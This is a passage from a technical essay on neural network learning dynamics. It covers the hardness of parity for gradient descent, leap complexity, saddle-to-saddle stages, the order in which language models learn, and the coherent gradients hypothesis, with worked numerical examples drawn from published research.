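*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) proved results of this kind for networks of any polynomial size, meaning the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The results require exponentially small noise in gradient descent. Gaussian elimination would still work with that little noise in the labels.

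An older theorem, by Michael Kearns, covers a broader class of learners. In his statistical query model, the learner can ask for the average of any bounded function of an example and its label, and receives an answer that is accurate only to within some tolerance. If the tolerance is 1/1,000, then by the count above, an answer that ignores the hidden parity is accurate enough for all but a million subsets, so each query rules out at most a million. Finding one subset among 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 10²⁴ queries. This limit does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging them. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, note that any family of models able to express all parities has the same difficulty, including standard networks whose width is only proportional to n.

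A function can be hard to learn in small steps even when there is always a path to a lower loss, because a small step along that path may barely lower the loss. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs pair by pair up a tree and can compute parity exactly. They proved that such a network has no bad local minima among settings whose parameters are as small as possible for the function they compute. From every other imperfect setting, there is also a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. But when the network gives "odd" and "even" equal weight on every input, moving the parameters a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), where n is the number of input bits. With 64 bits and r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻³³.

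Abbe and Sandon also drew 13-by-13 grids in which each square was black with probability one half, and labelled each grid by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers memorised the 1,000 training images instead of learning this short rule, and did no better than guessing on new images. For Gaussian elimination, 1,000 examples would have been more than enough to find the rule, even if the label had depended only on the squares in some unknown subset of the 169.

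### What the proof assumes

The subset must be secret because, for any particular subset, one could start the network at the solution. The choice of initial weights can also help less directly. A network can efficiently learn the parity of all n bits if each initial weight is randomly +1 or −1, although this may not hold for ordinary Gaussian weights.

The difficulty also depends on the inputs being uniformly random. If each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time, a guess that omits one position from the subset is right on 75% of inputs, and one that omits two is right on 62.5%. Accuracy then rises as a guess includes more of the correct positions, so training can improve the guess in small steps.

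The assumption about noise is harder to justify. In ordinary training, the fluctuations in a gradient come from the choice of examples, and they depend on the subset. A few hundred examples determine the subset, so the fluctuations contain the answer in a form that is hard to extract. Abbe and Sandon showed that a network with a carefully designed starting point can exploit this when its updates are exact, because training in effect makes it run another algorithm. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call that network highly synthetic but conclude that statistical queries do not fully explain why SGD fails on parity. They also list natural problems that are easier than the query model predicts.

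Their own proof applies to unmodified SGD, without artificial noise. The target is sin(u·x), a sine wave across d input numbers with an unknown direction u and so many oscillations that it behaves like a parity. They considered two-layer networks trained on one fresh example at a time. When the weights have almost no alignment with u, the average gradient is exponentially small, so the updates resemble a random walk, which in d dimensions rarely becomes aligned with any particular direction. For large d, the loss therefore stays almost exactly at its initial value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) updates, or about 10⁴³ when d is a million. This holds even if the network's own units are sine waves, one of which could match the target perfectly. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a small learning rate and a simplified loss.

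### Bayesian learning and intermediate targets

Bayesian learning weights every possible parameter setting by its prior probability and its fit to the data, then averages their predictions, rather than moving from one setting to another in small steps. Guess and check would do much the same with unlimited time. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* (2026), a post with slides from a talk by Kaarel Hänni on joint work with Dmitry Vaintrob, reports that such a learner favours functions that small circuits can compute, even in networks of arbitrary size. The learner then needs few examples to predict such a function well, for certain choices of prior and with several other caveats.

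A reader asked whether this meant a network could learn the parity of 1,000 bits, which takes a circuit of roughly 2,000 gates. The reply was yes for Bayesian learning and no for gradient descent. Parity has a short description and, on this result, enough volume for a Bayesian learner to find it. This case is the sharpest disagreement between the volume argument and the low-hanging fruit prior.

The same discussion describes a version of the problem that gradient descent can solve. For four bits, the network must output the parity of the first pair, the parity of the second pair and the parity of all four. Each pair is easy to learn, and the parity of all four bits is then the parity of the two results. Ordinary training is said to "just work" on this version, although methods that cannot learn new internal features still provably need exponential time or data.

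With 16 bits, the trained network first learned the 4-bit and 8-bit parities in its early layers and then combined them. With 8 bits the order was less clear, because the first layer had already partly learned the full parity. These experiments were unfinished and are described only briefly, without figures or learning curves. They do show that the impossibility result does not rule out learning with intermediate targets. The final function is the same in both versions, and only these targets make it learnable. A curriculum, which presents easier problems before harder ones, can supply similar steps.

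### Hidden progress on sparse parities

The search becomes feasible if the secret subset has only a few members. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, compared with about 10¹⁵ subsets of any size. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on these sparse parities, in which the subset contains k of the n positions. They tried 15 main configurations, with n up to 30 and k between 2 and 4. On every problem, each configuration had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the random trials succeeded within 100,000 updates.

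In almost all the architectures, accuracy stayed at chance for most of training and then rose abruptly. The timing of this rise does not fit blind search, although its abruptness resembles it. Blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet in a million trials no run finished much earlier than usual. The time needed to learn also depended mainly on the network's initial weights and hardly on which examples it saw. Making the network wider soon stopped helping, whereas a blind search would have kept getting faster with more parallel guesses.

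Barak and colleagues traced the success to a faint signal in the gradient, which can be seen in a single unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the product of that bit and the label, which is a product of k bits. If bit i is one of them, multiplying by it again cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is not, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The unit correlates more strongly with shorter products. With n input bits, the correlation is about n^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant bit and n^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one. For n = 100 and k = 4, these are roughly 1/1,000 and 1/100,000, so about a million examples are enough to tell the relevant bits apart. Each further bit in the subset makes the signal about ten times weaker, so large subsets are infeasible to learn.

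An idealised network shows why such progress stays invisible for so long. It divides the bits into groups, forms a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. One bit in each group is relevant. With three groups and every weight starting at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², because its gradient is the product of the other two relevant weights. This gives w = 1/(1 − t), with time t running from 0 to 1. If each group has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant ones add random interference of about 100 to each sum, so accuracy changes as follows:

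| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0000% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0002% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.03% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, and each increase speeds up the next, but accuracy rises only at the end. Barak and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their initial values. This distance rose steadily while accuracy was flat, and it distinguished the run from one on random labels.

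A plateau in the loss therefore doesn't prove that a network is learning nothing. This also changes how we should read the second premise, that a network learns a regularity only if learning part of it already lowers the loss. Half of the right subset is still useless for prediction, but shifting weight slightly towards the relevant bits does lower the average loss, by an amount too small to see on a plot. Learning then depends on whether this reduction is large enough for training to distinguish from noise in the time available.

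The proofs do not yet cover everything in the experiments. The theorem for ordinary two-layer networks requires a special initialisation and batches of roughly nᵏ examples, but networks also succeeded with batches of one example. On larger problems, training times grew faster than the power of n that fitted the results on smaller problems.

### Leap complexity

Between a function that a network can learn one variable at a time and one that it must learn all at once, there are many intermediate cases. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of the same three hidden bits, again written as +1 or −1:

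x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃

The function x₁x₂x₃ is a sparse parity. It has no correlation with any single bit or pair of bits, so the weights must align with all three bits together. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ also contains x₁ by itself, which the network can learn immediately. Once some units respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives the gradient a clear signal about x₂, and x₁x₂x₃ then does the same for x₃. This is sequential learning in the strict sense, because learning each term depends on having learned the one before it.

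The same three researchers generalised this in 2023. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, write the target as a sum of products and put the products in whatever order keeps the jumps smallest. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one product then adds:

leap = minimum over orderings of (maximum over products of the number of new variables)

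The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has leap 2, because x₃x₄ brings in two new variables whatever order the terms are added in. This definition applies to bits. For Gaussian inputs, a variable that enters at a higher power counts more than once.

If the input has d variables and only a few fixed ones matter, a function with leap L is predicted to take about d^(L−1) training steps, with a minimum of d. Each step uses a new example and updates a weight for every input variable, so the total computation is about d times the number of steps. In the table, linear methods are those that keep their features fixed and learn only how to weight them. Constants and logarithmic factors are left out.

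| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Steps if d = 1,000 | Examples for linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 10³ | d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10⁶ | d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10⁶ | d⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10¹⁵ | d⁶ |

Adding the three-variable product to the six-variable one makes the target longer to describe but about a billion times easier to learn, which a preference for short descriptions would not predict.

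The 2022 paper proves that, for two-layer networks on random bits in a standard limit of wide layers, a number of examples proportional to d is enough only if the leap is at most 1. The converse holds for almost all such functions; the exceptions include some with symmetric coefficients. The scaling for larger leaps is a conjecture. The 2023 paper proves a version of it for Gaussian inputs and certain nested products, with training modified to fit one layer at a time and keep the weights within limits. Its lower bounds apply to learners that receive noisy correlations, which do not quite match SGD either.

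Barzilai and Shamir partly filled that gap by proving that unmodified SGD needs about d^(k−1) steps, where k is the lowest degree at which the target correlates with any polynomial of its inputs. The proof again assumes Gaussian inputs and a simplified loss, and it covers only the first leap in a function. They also point out that training can take fewer steps than these bounds if it reuses batches or if the labels are transformed beforehand. Since most training outside language modelling makes many passes over the same data, the exact exponents may not apply there.

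The theory also assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows. If a target contains each relevant variable as a separate term plus the product of many of them, its leap is 1. A network would soon identify the relevant variables but might still have difficulty computing their product.

### Parity and natural data

Natural data differ from these examples in ways that mostly make learning easier. Abbe and Sandon measure the difficulty of a class of functions by the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen members. This average is 2⁻ⁿ for parities of n random bits, and they expect it to be far higher for images and sounds. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably already computes something slightly related to that pixel,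 and training can build on that. Abbe and Sandon argue this from plausibility and did not measure the correlations in real photographs.

Training on text has a similar advantage, because a model that predicts every next word trains on an enormous number of targets at once, and some may serve as intermediate steps towards others. In this respect it is closer to the 16-bit network with extra outputs than to a network trained only on the final parity. A language model may even learn Gaussian elimination from textbooks and write it out to solve a parity problem in a prompt.

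Parity-like problems occur outside theory. The check digit at the end of a payment card number depends on all the other digits, and if those are random, knowing all but one of them does not help predict it. Barak and colleagues leave open how often ordinary tasks in language or programming contain such a problem. Leap complexity cannot yet be used to answer this, because it is defined for independent inputs and a target with a known formula, and photographs and text have neither.

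## Learning in stages, in theory and in trained networks

Where leap complexity does not apply, researchers can study training directly, either by solving its equations or by testing copies of the network saved during training. Even the simplest network with an exact solution learns in stages, although its equations are smooth.

### A learning curve that can be calculated

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Adding a second layer changes how such a network learns without letting it compute anything new. Learning changes because each path from input to output now multiplies the input by two weights.

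Take one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights u and v. The network multiplies its input by a = u × v, and the correct multiplier is s. With the loss ½(s − a)², and with time in units that absorb the learning rate, gradient descent in very small steps gives

du/dt = v(s − a) and dv/dt = u(s − a)

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor. If the two start equal, they stay equal, so u² = v² = a, and

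da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

The factor a produces the plateau. While a is tiny it grows exponentially, doubling again and again, but the loss hardly changes. Once a is a sizeable fraction of s, the loss drops quickly, and learning slows only when the remaining error s − a is small. Starting from a₀, the network is halfway to its target at time

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s

Starting from a₀ = 0.001, reaching half the target takes about 1.04 units of time for s = 4 and 3.45 for s = 1. The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes ln(81)/(2s), or 0.55 and 2.20, whatever the starting value. A smaller starting value only lengthens the plateau before the climb. With a₀ = 0.000001, the halfway times are 1.90 and 6.91.

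Real data have many inputs and outputs. Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s. In data about animals, for instance, a mode might link wings and feathers to flying and laying eggs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the modes, then each mode follows the equation above independently of the others. By the time a mode with s = 4 is 90% learned, one with s = 1 is only 1.4% learned, so the loss falls in two separate steps.

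Small random initial weights do not line up with the modes, so the modes compete for hidden units. The formula was still a reasonable approximation in simulations with 32 items whose 1,000 features came from a branching tree. It also roughly fitted a network with a nonlinear activation function, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

Two further results connect this model to the argument about compression. The strength s adds up over the training examples, so the network learns a pattern that many examples share before one that few share. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, training keeps the strongest ones, which gives the best approximation possible at that width.

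### From one saddle to the next

On each plateau the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. One saddle is at the point where all the weights are zero, so training that begins with small weights starts near it. Once the network has learned the strongest mode, it is near a second saddle, where the other modes are still almost zero. Training that moves from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

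Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this picture beyond linear networks. They call a solution simple if the architecture can express it with few units, and what that means depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | Unit | Simpler solutions have |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hidden neuron | Lower rank |
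| ReLU (negative values become zero) | Hidden neuron | Fewer kinks in the function |
| Convolutional | Kernel, a small filter applied all over the image | Fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Fewer heads |

They start from the fact that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one, for example by duplicating a unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the copies. They prove that if the narrow network stopped learning because its gradient was zero, the matching wide network also has zero gradient. In the wide network this point is usually a saddle, since the extra units could still improve the fit. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients and remain identical, so a network with 100 units can behave like one with a few.

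A network comes close to such a state because some weights grow much faster than others. In linear networks, the weights along each mode grow exponentially at a rate set by the mode's strength. If the weights start at about ε, then when those along the strongest mode (strength s₁) reach 1, those along the second-strongest (strength s₂) have reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.001, that is 0.006 if the second mode is a quarter as strong as the first, but 0.5 if it is 90% as strong. Modes of similar strength are therefore learned at nearly the same time.

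In a simplified form of self-attention, the separation is between units. A unit's growth resembles dw/dt = w², the rule for the relevant weights in the idealised parity network. If two weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second is still below 0.02 when the first reaches 1. With exponential growth at equal rates, the second would have reached 0.5. The spacing of the stages therefore depends on the random starting values as well as the data. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhang, Saxe and Latham add that separation caused by the data produces low-rank weights, while separation caused by the initial values produces sparse ones.

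Simulations confirmed the two mechanisms' different predictions. Adding units hardly affected the plateaus of linear networks, but it shortened those of simplified attention, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more units. When all the modes were made equally strong, linear networks lost every plateau except the first, but attention still learned in stages.

The theory has two conditions. Training must start near a state in which the network acts like a narrower one that cannot fit the data, and it must leave each saddle along a path that adds only a few effective units. Networks with the tanh activation function, which flattens large values, generally fail the second condition. Their units line up early in training, as in a linear network, but the aligned units do not act as a single unit, because tanh(2x) is not 2 tanh(x). Deep networks also learned in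 stages in simulations, but the analysis of training covers only networks with two layers.

Even when the conditions hold, a small number of units does not guarantee a short description, because a single attention head has many weights and could take many bits to specify.

An earlier paper, *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023), studies transformers, the architecture of most language models. It proves that a simplified transformer learns in stages if its attention matrices are diagonal and its initial weights are small. Each stage raises the rank of the attention weights by at most one. For initial weights of size α, the length of a stage is roughly proportional to log(1/α), so reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the length.

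They then trained ordinary vision and language transformers without these restrictions. The difference between the current and initial weights had low rank, and the rank rose gradually during training. In image classifiers, the rise was clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. These experiments are closer to practice than the theorem, but they are weaker evidence of stages, because the measured rank would also rise gradually if many directions grew from the start at different speeds.

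### Large initial weights and fixed features

The same small linear network stops learning in stages if its initial weights are large. Suppose u starts at 10 and v at 0. To reach the target s = 1, v has to rise only to about 0.1, and u barely moves. The sum u² + v² therefore stays near 100 throughout, and the equation becomes

da/dt ≈ 100(s − a)

The error now shrinks by the same fraction in every interval from the first update, so there is no plateau, and a target of s = 4 would be half learned at the same time as a target of s = 1.

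Very wide networks can behave in the same way if their initial weights are not scaled down to compensate for the width. With thousands of units contributing to the output, a tiny change in each is enough to fit the data, so the features that the units compute stay almost as they were at the start. As Boix-Adserà and colleagues note, deep learning with large initial weights becomes a kernel method, in which the features are fixed and training only adjusts how they are combined. With squared error, the error in each component k of the target then follows

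errorₖ(t) = errorₖ(0) × e^(−λₖt)

where λₖ measures how strongly the initial features express that component. With λ = 4 for one component and λ = 1 for another, the second is 16% learned when the first is half learned. In the two-layer network with small weights, the corresponding figure was 0.8%.

Fixed-kernel networks are the clearest theoretical evidence that small updates don't imply sequential learning. Their individual weights move even less than those of a network that learns in stages, yet all the components start to improve at once. These networks also cannot use one learned feature to help find the next, an ability that made the staircase functions in the previous section easy to learn.

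There is no sharp boundary between the two regimes. As Zhang, Saxe and Latham increased the initial weights, the plateaus gradually shortened, and at intermediate sizes the network still learned approximately from simple to complex. Plateaus also appeared when the initial weights were large but had low rank, after the loss had first dropped exponentially. In another case the loss fell exponentially without stages, even though the network was learning new features.

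### One after another, or one because of another

A loss curve can fall in stages even when later learning does not depend on earlier learning. In the linear network with aligned weights, the modes do not interact, so the mode with s = 1 would still be half learned at time 3.45 if the data did not contain the mode with s = 4. The staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ also produces a staged loss curve, but its learning is sequential in the strict sense, because removing the first term would take away the signal that leads the network to x₂.

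Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine speed and dependence in one approximate rule. The time a network needs to acquire a computation is proportional to

conditional complexity / demand

The demand for a computation is the share of examples that need it, and its conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, x⁸ is probably hard to learn directly but easier for a network that has learned to square a number, since squaring three times gives x⁸.

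They tested the rule with small parity problems arranged in two levels. The answer to each "child" problem was the NAND of its "parent" problem's answer and another parity. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. When questions about children were 1.1 times as frequent as questions about parents, the networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently without going through the parents. The functions were the same in both cases, so an apparent prerequisite may be one only for a particular mix of data. The curves summarise only three random starts for each setting.

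A related experiment shows how learning part of a solution can lower the loss. In each of 32 tasks, the answer was the NAND of two parities, one specific to that task and one shared by all the tasks. Before learning either parity, a network can only predict that the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits per answer. Once it knows the task's own parity, half of the answers are certain and the rest have a loss of 1 bit each, so the average is 0.5 bits. In the example that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the loss levelled off near 0.5 bits and then fell again when the network learned the shared parity. Here too the loss curve has two steps, but the network could have learned either parity first.

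### What language models learn first

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can use these to see which regularities a language model learns first. The simplest candidates are n-gram statistics, which count how often a word occurs overall (n = 1), after a given word (n = 2), after a given pair of words (n = 3), and so on.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with statistics for single tokens and pairs of tokens in the text the models were trained on. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended the comparison to sequences of five words and to 1,418 checkpoints. It recorded the probabilities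 the models gave to about 78,000 words, in sentences absent from the training data.

The models' predictions correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies early in training, then with word pairs, then with progressively longer sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. Belrose and colleagues had found a similar pattern. The pattern also appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. When Michaelov and colleagues trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated with each other at 0.93 or more from the 80th update on.

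A weighted combination of word frequency, five-word statistics and similarity of meaning to the context matched the models' predictions best when word frequency mattered most. At that point, it accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the predictions. Later in training it accounted for less, but still at least half, even in the largest models. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word statistics justified.

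These results establish an order, but it could have several causes. Long word sequences are rarer than single words, so estimating their frequencies takes more text, and a compressor would also start with single words. Since language models rarely see the same text twice, the effects of more data and of more updates are again hard to separate. Models that read about 0.5 million tokens per update generally went through the phases in fewer updates than Pythia, which read about 2 million. If the amount of text alone determined the timing, they would have needed about four times as many updates as Pythia. This suggests that other factors matter, although the training texts also differed, which complicates the comparison. The changes in correlation also overlap, as they would if the model were learning several statistics at different speeds.

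Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for dependence more directly. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

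The models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs. Copying came first, then tasks such as changing capitalization, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best accuracy. They suggest that a weak model can pass this relative threshold early without being able to do the task.

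The evidence that composite tasks depend on simple ones is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. The 54 include ties, and there could be many of these because there were only about 20 checkpoints.

A fixed threshold also favours simple tasks appearing before composite ones, even if learning the composite task does not depend on learning the simple ones. Suppose a model performs each of two operations correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. Both simple tasks pass the 80% threshold, but the composite task, at 72%, does not. Showing dependence would require removing a component from the training data and checking whether the model learned the composite task later. Liu and colleagues could not do this with published checkpoints.

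They also predicted each composite task's learning curve from tasks whose internal representations in the model were similar. When these included other composite tasks, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. With only simple tasks, the average error rose in every model, for example from 7 to 21 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Knowing when a model learns simple tasks is therefore not enough to predict well when it learns to combine them.

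### Many jumps in one smooth curve

The average loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, which seems to count against learning in stages. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that it need not. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, which it has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently needed ones first, and the frequency of the k-th is proportional to k^−(1+α). If each quantum lowers the loss equally on the examples that need it, the loss still to be removed after n quanta is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

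(n+1)^−(1+α) + (n+2)^−(1+α) + … ≈ n^−α / α

This is a power law, the smooth relation researchers find between a model's average loss and its size or amount of training. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta removes about 60% of the remaining loss.

They tested the model on 500 parity tasks, each based on 3 of 100 bits, whose frequencies followed this rule with α = 0.4. The most common task made up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05%, so the network could learn the hundredth task with no visible effect on the average loss. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly. In a similar experiment with 64 tasks, Minniti and colleagues found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single task. The networks generally learned frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of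 −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

A smooth loss curve does not show whether a network learned in hidden jumps or gradually, and neither does the curve's exponent. Suppose that every component improves gradually from the first update, as in a fixed-kernel network, at a rate proportional to its frequency. The average loss at time t is then a sum of exponentials, and for large t it falls in proportion to t^(−α/(1+α)). The quantization model, in which the network learns each component in a jump, predicts the same power law if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

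Looking at single predictions helps, but does not settle the question. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on more than one quantum, but gradual improvement would produce much the same pattern. The comparisons are also between finished models, so they provide little evidence about the order of learning within one training run.

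In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) track the loss on individual examples during training and divide each change among directions in parameter space. An example that needs two skills can then show two separate drops in loss. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss changed at similar times. Grouping by total loss separated examples only by digit position, while grouping by direction also picked out those that required carrying. They also report interpretable groups in English text.

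The formula finds the moment when a curve bends most sharply. Since every curve has such a moment, the evidence for a real breakthrough is that examples with the same timing also share a recognisable skill.

Minniti and colleagues looked for quanta in a small transformer that had learned to write numbers as English words from 300 examples. They divided its learning into 13 candidate units. The transformer acquired three of these almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint and most of the rest between about 250 and 1,500 updates. Then they wrote a short program for the same task and used its intermediate steps as extra training targets for another transformer. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, from 61.7% to 89.0%. They removed the extra targets after training, so the architecture could represent a better solution than ordinary training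 had found. They have not yet tried this on natural language, where they think complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

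## The hypothesis that related examples reinforce each other's updates

In a linear network, a pattern that many examples share has a greater strength than one that few share, so the network learns it sooner. In 2020, Chatterjee proposed that something similar happens in all networks trained by gradient descent, and that it explains why they generalise. He called this the coherent gradients hypothesis. It has four steps:

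1. Similar examples have similar gradients, or at least gradients with some similar components.
2. In the average over a batch, components that many gradients share add up, while those peculiar to one example stay small.
3. Each update is proportional to the average gradient, so the parameters move fastest in the shared directions.
4. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once, and the trained network depends little on any single example.

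The six-weight model described earlier, in which the weight on a shared feature outgrew the private ones, is a simple case. The examples interact only when the program averages their gradients, so if gradient descent finds what they have in common, it must do so through this average.

### Coherence

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure how well the gradients agree with a ratio:

coherence = (length of the average gradient)² / average of (length of each gradient)²

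For a small learning rate, the numerator is proportional to how much the average loss falls in one update. The denominator is proportional to how much it would fall if each example had its own copy of the network, updated using only that example's gradient. Coherence is therefore the fraction of this ideal improvement that a shared update achieves. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical, 1/m if m gradients are perpendicular to each other, and 0 if they cancel out, as they do at the end of training.

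Suppose 100 gradients each have the same shared part, of length 0.5, and a private part of length 1 that is perpendicular to the shared part and to every other private part. In the average, the shared part still has length 0.5, but each private part shrinks to 1/100 = 0.01. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the average is 0.5² + 100 × 0.01² = 0.26. Each gradient has squared length 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, so the coherence is 0.26/1.25, or about 0.21. The shared part is fifty times as long as any private part in the average, even though it is only half as long in each gradient.

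Multiplying coherence by the number of examples gives the m-coherence, here about 21. Chatterjee and Zielinski interpret it as the number of examples, including itself, that one example's update helps. A small step along one example's gradient lowers its own loss in proportion to 1.25 and the loss on each of the other 99 in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a fifth as much. The m-coherence is therefore 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, even though the step helps all 100 examples. The m-coherence also grows with the sample size. For 10,000 gradients of this kind it would be about 2,000, although the coherence would still be about 0.2.

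The same numbers show how coherence could lead to generalisation. The loss on a new example with the same shared part and its own private part would fall in proportion to 0.25, compared with an average of 0.26 for the training examples, so 96% of the improvement would carry over. Without the shared part, the training loss would fall in proportion to only 0.01, making learning 26 times slower, and the loss on the new example would not fall at all.

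However, this describes a single update, and an explanation of generalisation has to cover the whole training run. At the start of training, the parameters do not depend on the training examples, so the gradients of training and new examples come from the same distribution. This stops being true as the network fits its training set.

### Algorithmic stability

A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example with another from the same source hardly changes the result. Suppose we train a network on 1,000 photographs, then train it again after swapping photograph 17 for a new one. The second network was not trained on the original photograph 17, so its loss on that photograph is a sample of the loss on new data, while the first network's loss on it is a training loss. The difference between these two losses, averaged over all the photographs we might have drawn, is exactly the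 generalisation gap.

Because this equality holds for any training procedure, stability alone does not explain why a network generalises. A network that memorises random labels is unstable for the same reason that it fails to generalise. The hypothesis adds the claim that coherence makes training stable. If we remove one of the 100 examples above, the other 99 still push the parameters in the shared direction, but the private direction of the missing example disappears from the average.

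Chatterjee and Zielinski prove a bound by comparing two runs that start from the same parameters and differ in one training example. Updates that include this example push the runs apart, by an amount that depends on how much the gradients of two examples typically differ. Later updates can magnify the separation. With m training examples and L for the greatest length a gradient can have, they obtain

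generalisation gap ≤ (L²/m) × sum over all updates of [learning rate × √(2(1 − coherence)) × later magnification]

The bound is lower when there are more examples, fewer updates or more coherent gradients. Coherence early in training matters most, because early differences have longer to grow.

Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound "extremely loose" and use it only as a qualitative guide. If each update could magnify the separation by 1%, 10,000 updates could magnify it by a factor of 10⁴³. Coherence also has very little effect on the bound. When they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, the m-coherence peaked at about 40 in a sample of 50,000 images. That is a coherence of 0.0008, which lowers the square root by only 0.04%. The bound is therefore almost the same for real images as for random ones, but the network generalises only on the real ones.

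The worked example suggests why this approach has trouble. Any two of the 100 gradients differ by √2, the distance between their private parts, and would differ by the same amount without the shared part. So shared structure does not make a single update less sensitive to the choice of examples, but it does make the loss fall sooner, before the private parts have moved the parameters very far.

### Private directions in a long training run

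In the simplest cases, a long training run does not end up memorising everything, even though every update also moves the parameters a little in the private directions. This is because the same remaining error drives movement in both the shared and the private directions. Once movement in the shared direction has removed most of the error, little is left to drive movement in the private ones.

The six-weight model ended with a shared weight of 0.8 and private weights of 0.2 each. If we fit a similar linear model to 100 examples with a shared feature of size 0.5 and private features of size 1, the shared feature supplies 96% of each prediction when the training error reaches zero. The model then predicts 96% of the correct value for a new example, and further training doesn't change this.

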